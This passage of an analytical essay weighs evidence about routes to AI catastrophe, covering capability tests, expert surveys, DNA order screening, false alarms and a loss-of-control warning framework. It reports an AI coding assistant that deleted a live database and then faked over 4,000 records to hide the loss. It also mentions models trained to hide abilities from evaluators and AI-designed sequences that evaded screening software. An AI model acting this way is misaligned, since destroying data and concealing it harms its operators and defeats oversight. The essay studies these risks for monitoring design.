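A second silent reading should usually count for much less than the first. If the analyst applied the same probabilities again, the probability of the monitored route would fall to 3% and that of disempowerment would rise to 64%. But if the test missed a dangerous ability the first time because its questions were badly chosen, it will probably miss it again, so the second reading adds almost nothing, however many models the developer tests.

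### Where the probabilities could come from

The 0.1 for the monitored route is the rate at which the test misses a dangerous model. Evaluators could estimate it by training 50 models to have the ability and hide it, then asking a separate team to test them. If the team missed five, the estimate would be 0.1. The real rate could be higher, since a model that hides an ability without such training might do it in a way the evaluators never tried.

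An experiment that gives models tools could supply the 0.5, which is the probability that the alarm stays silent for a model that is dangerous with tools. Suppose 14 models succeed at a dangerous task when they have tools, and 7 of them scored below the alarm threshold on the knowledge test. The probability is then 7/14, or 0.5. The share of below-threshold models that succeed with tools, which might be 7 out of 20, would be the wrong figure because it estimates the probability that a model is dangerous with tools when the alarm is silent.

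The 0.9 for disempowerment can't come from an experiment, and it may be too high, because AI that can replace most workers would probably also be good at finding software flaws. But a test this year is weak evidence about a catastrophe in 2045 by any route. The test would probably give no warning whichever route the catastrophe took, so the lack of a warning should barely change the weights.

| Change to the example | Monitored capability | Tools | Disempowerment |
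|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 19% | 39% | 42% |
| The test misses 40% of dangerous models, not 10% | 48% | 25% | 27% |
| Silence has a probability of 0.2 under the tool route | 24% | 20% | 55% |
| Silence has a probability of 0.5 under disempowerment | 23% | 48% | 29% |
| The reading comes decades early (0.8, 0.85 and 0.9) | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| The starting weights are 85%, 10% and 5% | 47% | 28% | 25% |

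*Weights after a silent reading. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.*

The ranking of the routes depends heavily on the miss rate. If the other figures stay the same, the monitored capability becomes the most likely route again once the test misses more than 22.5% of dangerous models. Few evaluators could currently say with confidence whether their test's miss rate is above or below that threshold.

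Where experiments are impossible, analysts can ask experts how an indicator would change their estimate of the harm. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports such a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

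Those two numbers imply that one in six human-caused epidemics would come in a year when the indicators gave no warning, if 0.3% is the risk in a year without the capabilities and years with and without them are equally likely. This estimate is useful because it turns a vague belief about virology tests into a number that others can dispute. But it is still only a belief, and it covers every human-caused epidemic, including those in which AI played no part.

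### Scoring evidence by what it rules out

Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA, developed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a method that avoids probabilities. An analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then scores each cell from −2 (the evidence is highly inconsistent with the hypothesis) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst adds up only the negative scores and favours the hypothesis with the fewest points against it. The analyst leaves out evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, because it doesn't help to choose between them.

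For the three routes, a small table might look like this.

| Evidence | Monitored capability | Tools | Disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent reading on the flaw-finding test | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Tools add little to weak models' results | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Labour's share of income stays steady | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Total of negative scores | −2 | −1 | −1 |

*Invented scores.*

Heuer's ACH is attractive here because analysts who have spent years on one route must fill in the columns for the others, and they soon see which evidence fails to distinguish between the routes. They also have to name future observations that would count against each hypothesis, which is a good way to find new indicators.

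The total is much less useful because it ranks the monitored capability last whatever its starting weight. If the analyst had begun with 95% on that route, 3% on tools and 2% on disempowerment, Bayes' theorem would still leave it at 74% after the silent reading. ACH also favours vague routes. A prediction that people will slowly lose influence at some unspecified time rules out very little, so its column collects few negative scores. Under Bayes' theorem, a vague hypothesis gains less support because it spreads its probability over many possible results.

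*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested the method (ACH) on 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation. A randomly chosen half were given a half-day course in ACH and told to use it, while the rest worked however they liked. The analysts were mostly new to the job, with an average of 14 months' experience.

Each analyst had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts had 12 pieces of evidence about him, such as the language he spoke, and knew what share of each tribe had each trait. Under Bayes' theorem, treating the pieces of evidence as independent, the most likely tribe was the one with 30% of the population, at 46%, followed by the largest tribe at 31%.

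| | Trained in ACH | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well each item separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

*Results from Dhami and colleagues. One untrained analyst's choice is missing from the last row.*

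Training made the analysts more thorough but hardly more accurate. It also seems to have led them to ignore the population shares, which correspond to the starting weights in the route example. ACH has no step for including such information. In addition, 19 of the 25 trained analysts didn't follow the method fully, because they counted evidence for a tribe as well as evidence against it.

The analysts in the same experiment also gave a probability for each tribe. In a companion paper published in 2018, the researchers found that the ACH group's probabilities were less coherent than the other group's, meaning that they strayed further from rules such as the requirement to add up to 100%. They were also marginally less accurate.

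A sample of 50 is too small to rule out a modest benefit, and more experienced analysts might use the method better. Dhami and colleagues also describe an earlier study of 24 people in which ACH reduced the tendency to favour a first guess, but only among those with no experience of analysis. The task was also unusually tidy. Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, point out that earlier tests gave people numerical evidence and treated it as perfectly accurate. Evidence about AI is rarely like that. But starting weights matter more when the evidence is messier, so the habit of ignoring them would probably do more damage. For AI routes, it is worth drawing up the table without the total at the bottom.

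### What experts say about the routes

Starting weights usually come from expert opinion. An early attempt to collect it was Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers at organisations working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and "other":

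- a single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world
- many AI systems learn to seek influence and later fail catastrophically
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence over the future
- AI makes a war between humans far worse
- somebody deliberately misuses AI outside such a war

The median answers were similar, between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other", but most of the researchers had strong and conflicting opinions about which routes were more likely. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

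Suppose the analyst in the updating example reserves the 20% for "other" routes that nobody has listed, shrinks the remaining weights to make room, and guesses that an unlisted route would produce silence with a probability of 0.7. After a silent reading, the unlisted routes have a probability of 35%, compared with 27% for disempowerment, and no developer has an indicator for them.

The results are now mainly of historical interest, because the respondents answered more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer and larger survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, held in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, participants saw the others' anonymous answers and reasons, and could change their own. Each expert rated up to 24 risks, but only those within their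 expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

The experts estimated the chance that each risk would lead to a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy.

| Risk | If governments and companies carry on as now | With practical, cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
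| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |

*Average estimates from Saeri and colleagues, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.*

The experts thus took a concentration of power nearly as seriously as weapons. The intervals overlap so much that the order of these four risks could easily differ in another sample. The intervals also understate how much the experts disagreed, because they show the uncertainty in the average, not the spread of individual answers. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophic outcomes are.

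These percentages don't translate directly into starting weights. The categories overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could count as either of the top two. One catastrophe could also result from several risks at once. No category matches the tool-augmented route either, because a weak model with strong software could count as a dangerous capability or as a weapon.

The most recent panel comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) in May and June. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often named cyberattacks and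 AI errors in critical infrastructure as causes, followed by military systems, then transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

Experts estimated the chance that AI causes a far larger catastrophe by 2100, one that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress by 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

These definitions partly determine which routes can appear in the results. A permanent loss of influence that kills nobody could not count as a catastrophe in that question, however likely the experts thought it was. The institute asked about democracy separately, and the median expert saw roughly a 25% chance that, with rapid progress, two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. These answers don't show whether the experts consider lost influence more or less likely than mass death, because the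 two questions concern different harms, dates and thresholds.

Some forecasters who attributed a large share of all catastrophic risk to AI also doubted that the routes are separate, arguing that AI is becoming part of every path to catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes a similar point about disempowerment. People who depend on AI-run institutions may be less able to survive a disaster, and a disaster may push them to hand over more control. For the weights to add up to 100%, analysts would need a category for mixed routes or a rule for assigning them.

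Medians also hide how much people disagree about the total risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants, in which the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Individuals are also unsure of their own answers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts about AI, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

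People who answer such surveys may not be typical. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* warns that researchers who find the subject silly may throw the questionnaire away. Saeri and colleagues could track 826 of the people they invited, and only 163 of those completed the survey. This self-selection probably makes the total risk look too high. Its effect on the split between routes is harder to guess, because people who worry about rogue AI and people who worry about inequality both have a reason to reply.

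### How a question's wording shifts the answer

The number of parts in a question can also change the weights. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this with support theory, which holds that people judge the probability of a description by how much support for it comes to mind. A more detailed description brings more support to mind, so people often give the parts of an event a higher total probability than the event itself.

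In two experiments, some undergraduates forecast terrorist attacks as a whole, while others gave separate forecasts for attacks by Al Qaeda and attacks by anyone else. On average, the separate forecasts added up to 2.4 times the single forecast, although both covered the same attacks.

An analyst could therefore raise the weight of disempowerment without any new evidence by listing the economy, culture and the state as three routes. If each were estimated at 8%, the total would rise from the original 15% to 24%. A developer could do the same for its own tests by listing ten kinds of cyberattack. The car mechanics and students who judged fault trees made this mistake, giving a cause more weight when it was split into two branches.

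The 2020 survey's results may partly reflect how it divided up the scenarios. Three of its five named scenarios involve misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave those three a combined 50%. Someone who split the probability equally among all six options without thinking would give the same total. The respondents clearly did think, since their answers varied so much, but a survey with one misalignment scenario and three kinds of war might have produced a very different total for misalignment.

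Researchers can check for this by asking one random group about the whole route and another about its parts. If the answers differ, the gap shows roughly how much the wording contributes. Rescaling the estimates to add up to 100% is sensible, but it doesn't fix this problem, because the route with the most parts keeps its advantage.

People also give vivid stories too much weight because they come to mind more easily. A city without power is easier to picture than a slow decline in how much governments need their citizens. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may have found it easier to imagine catastrophic harm from security disasters than from gradual social changes. A respondent in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) said the top misconception was that catastrophe "stems from rogue AI, and not slow structural harms to society that accumulate".

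Adding detail to a scenario makes it more vivid but less probable. Suppose a scenario needs five things to go wrong, and each has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened. The whole scenario then has only about a 33% chance, though a reader may find it more convincing with every step. This applies to detailed accounts of gradual disempowerment as much as to stories about an AI takeover.

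Recent events have a similar effect. The newest surveys all closed before the Hugging Face break-in became public in July 2026. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, on a survey of national security professionals, quotes someone who is sure that the recent incidents would have changed the answers. Some change would be justified, because the incidents are evidence that AI systems attack organisations without being told to. But they are almost no evidence of whether AI will weaken voters or workers, and people surveyed this month would probably still rank those risks lower than before.

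RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most, and concluded that most were not preoccupied with existential threats. The answers are a useful corrective to surveys that ask directly about extinction, because an open question doesn't suggest a scenario. But they are a poor basis for weighting the routes, because people answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, and a researcher can worry most about a harm that is common and fairly small.

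### Should the numbers steer budgets?

Some analysts want to use these estimates to decide how much to spend on monitoring each route. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international risk management standard that advises organisations to match their effort to the expected harm. Supporters can add that every budget already implies some weights, and that writing them down at least lets critics see them. For example, a developer that spends nine tenths of its monitoring money on tests of hacking and virology is giving those routes heavy weight, even if nobody has written down a probability.

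Others think the numbers are too uncertain for this. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is "no scientific way" to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. If a developer divided $10 million according to the weights in the updating example, disempowerment would get $4.2 million. If the test's miss rate were 40% instead of 10%, it would get $2.7 million, so a single guess about a test would move $1.5 million. On this view, analysts should rank the routes and leave the amounts to people who can weigh other considerations.

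Ranking the routes isn't much safer than giving each a percentage. The same change in the miss rate moves the monitored capability from last place to first. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the top two risks are half a percentage point apart, which a ranking would hide. A ranking also doesn't show whether the last route deserves a little money or none.

Across the six versions of the updating example, the weight on disempowerment ranges from 16% to 55%, on tools from 20% to 48%, and on the monitored capability from 19% to 58%. If real estimates varied this much, a developer couldn't justify spending everything on one route, and would have no basis for arguing over whether disempowerment should get 20% or 25% of the budget. Even a precise weight wouldn't fully settle the decision, because extra monitoring may do little to detect a likely route.

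## What to monitor when several routes are open

A developer that accepts that several routes can lead to the same harm can use its monitoring resources in four ways. It can keep monitoring one capability, monitor a step that several routes share, give every route its own indicator, or look for signs of the harm itself.

### Three routes and two indicators

Suppose a harm can happen by three routes, and each route needs all of its steps:

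- Route 1: *a*, *c*, *d*
- Route 2: *b*, *c*, *d*
- Route 3: *e*, *f*

Watching *a* covers only route 1. Watching *c* or *d* covers routes 1 and 2, because neither route can succeed without both steps. No step appears in all three routes, so covering them all takes at least two indicators, one on *c* or *d* and the other on *e* or *f*.

The table assumes that the total risk is 5%, that route 1 accounts for 50% of it, route 2 for 20% and route 3 for 30%, and that each reading that shows no warning reduces the risk it covers by 90%.

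| Steps watched | Routes covered | Risk left if every indicator is silent |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 2.75% |
| *c* | 1 and 2 | 1.85% |
| *c* and *e* | all | 0.5% |
| *a*, *b* and *e* | all | 0.5% |

*Invented figures.*

Giving each route its own indicator takes three tests to do what two can do, but the third test provides some insurance. If the test for *c* turns out to be worthless, neither route 1 nor route 2 is monitored, and the true figure in the third row is 3.65%. If the test for *a* is worthless, the indicator on *b* still works, and the figure in the last row is 2.75%.

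An indicator on a shared step can also cover routes nobody has listed. If an attacker finds a fourth route through *g*, *c* and *d*, an indicator on *c* covers it, but indicators on *a* and *b* do not. No set of indicators in the table would cover a fourth route through *g* and *h*, so only signs of the harm itself would reveal it.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

One shared step in biology is buying custom-made DNA, which people who engineer viruses usually do. The supplier can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Washington think tank IFP, claims that almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic depends on synthetic DNA or RNA. IFP's researchers and their partners compared this step with more than 200 others and found none as promising. Restricting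 certain laboratory animals, for instance, would only push an attacker towards a pathogen that doesn't require them.

Order screening works the same way whether the customer had help from a frontier model, a weak model with good software, or a human expert. It therefore covers several routes that a virology test would miss. It also lets the supplier refuse the order.

People disagree about how many suppliers have to take part in screening. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* warns that one poorly regulated supplier can defeat the system for everyone. IFP thinks partial coverage can work if attackers can't tell which suppliers screen. It points to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted it, although fewer than 2% of cars had it.

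The comparison with cars is weaker than it looks, because somebody planning a biological attack might need only a few orders, while a car thief may steal many cars. If 2% of cars have a transmitter, a thief who steals 50 cars has about a 64% chance of taking at least one with a transmitter. IFP's own model shows the difference, since raising coverage from 10% to 20% of suppliers adds almost no protection, and protection improves quickly only above 50% or 60%.

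IFP therefore wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If those figures held and an attacker chose a supplier at random, the supplier would have roughly a 72% chance of stopping the order (0.8 × 0.9). If the attacker knew which suppliers didn't screen, the chance would be close to zero. ChinaTalk's warning is right in the second case, so it is very important to keep that information from attackers.

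Screening of synthetic DNA orders still has gaps. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. It takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for a legal requirement to screen orders, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

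Even universal screening would need regular updates. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* expects screening against fixed lists to miss AI-designed agents over time. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an early case from October 2025, when researchers reported that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could get past screening software in computer tests. The software companies had shipped fixes before the study appeared. An indicator on a shared step can therefore stop working even though attackers still need that step.

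### How much warning each signal leaves

Signals closer to the harm usually cover more routes, but they leave less time to act. A developer can give a model a virology test before releasing it, whereas a suspicious DNA order appears only after somebody has started work. A cluster of patients with an unknown disease would reveal an epidemic that began by any route, including a natural one, but by then the disease is spreading. Vaccines are a slow response at that stage. As IFP notes, low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate COVID-19 vaccine coverage, even though the rollout was the fastest in history.

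An alarm is useful only if the response takes less time than the warning time. Suppose an indicator on *a* gives 24 months' warning, one on *c* gives 9 months, and signs of the harm itself give 1 month. The table shows how much of the risk people could still act on.

| Indicator | Response takes 2 weeks | Response takes 6 months | Response takes 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step *a* | 50% | 50% | 50% |
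| Step *c* | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Signs of the harm | 100% | 0% | 0% |

*Invented figures, with the same routes as before and perfect indicators.*

The best indicator depends on how quickly people can respond. A developer that can withdraw a model within hours can rely on later signals than one that has published the weights. Preparing to respond faster has the same effect as a better indicator. If the people responsible cut their response time from 18 months to 6, the share of the risk they can act on rises from 50% to 70% without any new test.

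Statistics such as labour's share of income could move for years before a slow loss of human influence became permanent. But people would be losing the leverage they need to respond during those years, so their response would become slower as the evidence improved.

### The cost of false alarms

More indicators also mean more false alarms. If a developer has ten independent indicators, and each gives a false alarm in 5% of years in which nothing is wrong, there will be at least one false alarm in about 40% of those years (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With only the two indicators needed for the three routes above, the figure is just under 10%.

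Frequent false alarms make a real one harder to believe. If the danger is real in one year out of a hundred and always sets off an alarm, then with one indicator, about one in six of the years with an alarm is dangerous. Ten indicators produce more false alarms, so the share falls to about one in 41.

The developer could raise each threshold until ten indicators together gave a false alarm in only 5% of years. Each indicator would then have to give a false alarm in only about 0.5% of years, and would probably miss more real dangers. Or the developer could wait until two indicators gave alarms in the same year. False alarms would meet that condition in about 9% of years. This rule suits harms that affect several indicators at once, but it could miss an attack by a single route.

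Real indicators are rarely independent. If the same faulty software runs all ten tests, their false alarms will occur in the same years, so fewer years will have any. But the average will still be one false alarm every two years.

A step is also more useful to monitor if it helps distinguish attacks from legitimate work. Every biological attack might need a pipette, but so does almost every legitimate experiment, so an indicator based on pipette sales would constantly raise false alarms. IFP prefers monitoring DNA orders partly because the sequence is evidence of what the customer intends to make.

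False alarms are less disruptive when the first response is small. A developer could respond to a single alarm by repeating the test and asking an outside evaluator to check the result, and pause its work only if the second result agrees with the first. These checks take time, so this approach works poorly for signals that arrive late.

### Testing a framework for loss of control

In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) borrow a method that US intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War to warn of missile launches and troop movements. The three work at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. An indicator is a behaviour that analysts have decided to look for, and an indication is documented evidence that it has occurred. Their seven indicators, which include scheming, deception and self-preservation, are the ones that Chin and colleagues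 report. Evidence about these behaviours determines a warning level.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same behaviour |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators in one system |
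| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work, and harm is occurring on a large scale |

*Condensed from Tkeshelashvili and colleagues.*

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think loss of control will most likely emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social life, the economy and decision-making. They also discuss "passive" loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. But all seven indicators describe how AI systems behave.

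A city could spend ten years handing its decisions on housing, schools and policing to AI systems that do exactly what officials ask. By the end, no official would remember how to do the work, so nobody would dare to switch the systems off. The city would still be at Level 0, because the systems never deceived anyone, sought extra resources or resisted being switched off.

The IST researchers could reply that they define loss of control as an AI system departing from its authorised limits, which hasn't happened in this city. The indicators fit that definition, and some of them would catch other gradual changes, such as a model slowly becoming more manipulative. But a reader told to expect a gradual shift of influence across society may take Level 0 as evidence that no such shift is happening.

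Adding more indicators of the same kind wouldn't cover a route that the existing ones miss. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) uses 13 indicators, grouped under three factors, and again bases them on the observable behaviour of AI systems. In the abstract example, adding more tests for *a* can improve the reading on route 1 but leaves route 3 uncovered.

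*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) is a better starting point because it also examines the decisions of whoever is supposed to be in control. Its scenarios include someone deploying a system that only appears compliant, and a shutdown that comes too late or not at all. The city could turn this into an indicator by switching off its housing system for one day a year and counting how many cases the staff can still decide correctly. A falling count would indicate the harm itself, even if the system behaved perfectly.

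The warning levels are also hard to apply to actual incidents. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe an AI coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025 and then created over 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss. They identify deception, self-preservation and scheming as indicators in this case. Together with the concealment and the damage, these meet most of the description of Level 4. But they also call the incident isolated and quickly contained, which fits Level 2. Two careful analysts could assign it different levels because the framework doesn't specify how many Level 4 conditions must hold.

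Another difficulty is that the levels treat testing and real use as separate. The July attack on Hugging Face began in an evaluation, which suggests Level 1, but it reached a real company's systems.

The IST researchers acknowledge that loss of control could happen through pathways nobody foresaw, and that the systems may already be widely used by Level 4. They don't say which level applies now.

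### Why keep one simple tripwire?

Given these problems, a developer might prefer to set one tripwire of the kind Karnofsky proposed and promise how it will respond if the tripwire is crossed. Managers can remember a single threshold, and outsiders can check whether the developer kept its promise. With ten indicators, a developer that wants to continue can usually find several that look reassuring.

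Suppose a tripwire covers half the risk and the developer acts on 90% of its alarms. It then offers protection against 45% of the risk. A set of ten indicators covers everything, but after years of false alarms the developer acts on only 30% of them, which gives 30%. The larger set is better only if the developer would act on more than 45% of its alarms. (These figures are invented, and they assume that every indicator detects the danger it covers.)

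This is a good argument for attaching the most demanding commitment to one clear threshold, but it doesn't justify ignoring everything else. The developer could keep the tripwire for decisions to pause or withhold a model, and use a few other indicators, chosen to cover the remaining routes, to decide what to investigate next. An alarm from one of these would take some staff time to investigate, so the developer could tolerate more false alarms.

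### Publishing the routes a test does not cover

When any indicator gives no warning, a developer can publish the reading along with the routes to harm that it does not cover. For the regional blackout, a developer might attach this table to a low score on its flaw-finding test.

| Route | Does the test cover it? | Who could watch it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers use the model to find a software flaw | Yes | The developer |
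| Attackers find a flaw with other software that the model operates | Only if testers connected that software | The developer, with outside evaluators |
| An engineer gives away a password | No | The grid operator |
| Staff obey a forged order | No | The grid operator and its regulator |
| A route that nobody has listed | No | Nobody in particular; the operator can practise restoring power |

Supporters of capability thresholds could accept this because it leaves the test, the threshold and the promised response unchanged. Their critics would get a public statement that the absence of a warning on one route isn't evidence about the others. Naming the missing routes should also help readers judge the total risk, since the students and mechanics in the fault-tree experiments gave far too little weight to causes missing from the diagram.

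Publishing the routes could also help attackers. A table that names a type of route, such as a stolen password, would give them little new information, but a list of DNA suppliers that don't screen would remove the uncertainty that IFP's plan relies on. Developers should therefore publish the general routes and give sensitive details only to regulators or outside evaluators.

The list could also turn into boilerplate, with the same five routes under every model and nobody responsible for any of them. The last column makes this less likely, because a grid operator named there can object that it has no such monitoring. Developers could also explain each change since the previous model. Readers should be able to find the new test behind any change from "no" to "yes", and the reason for removing any route from the table.
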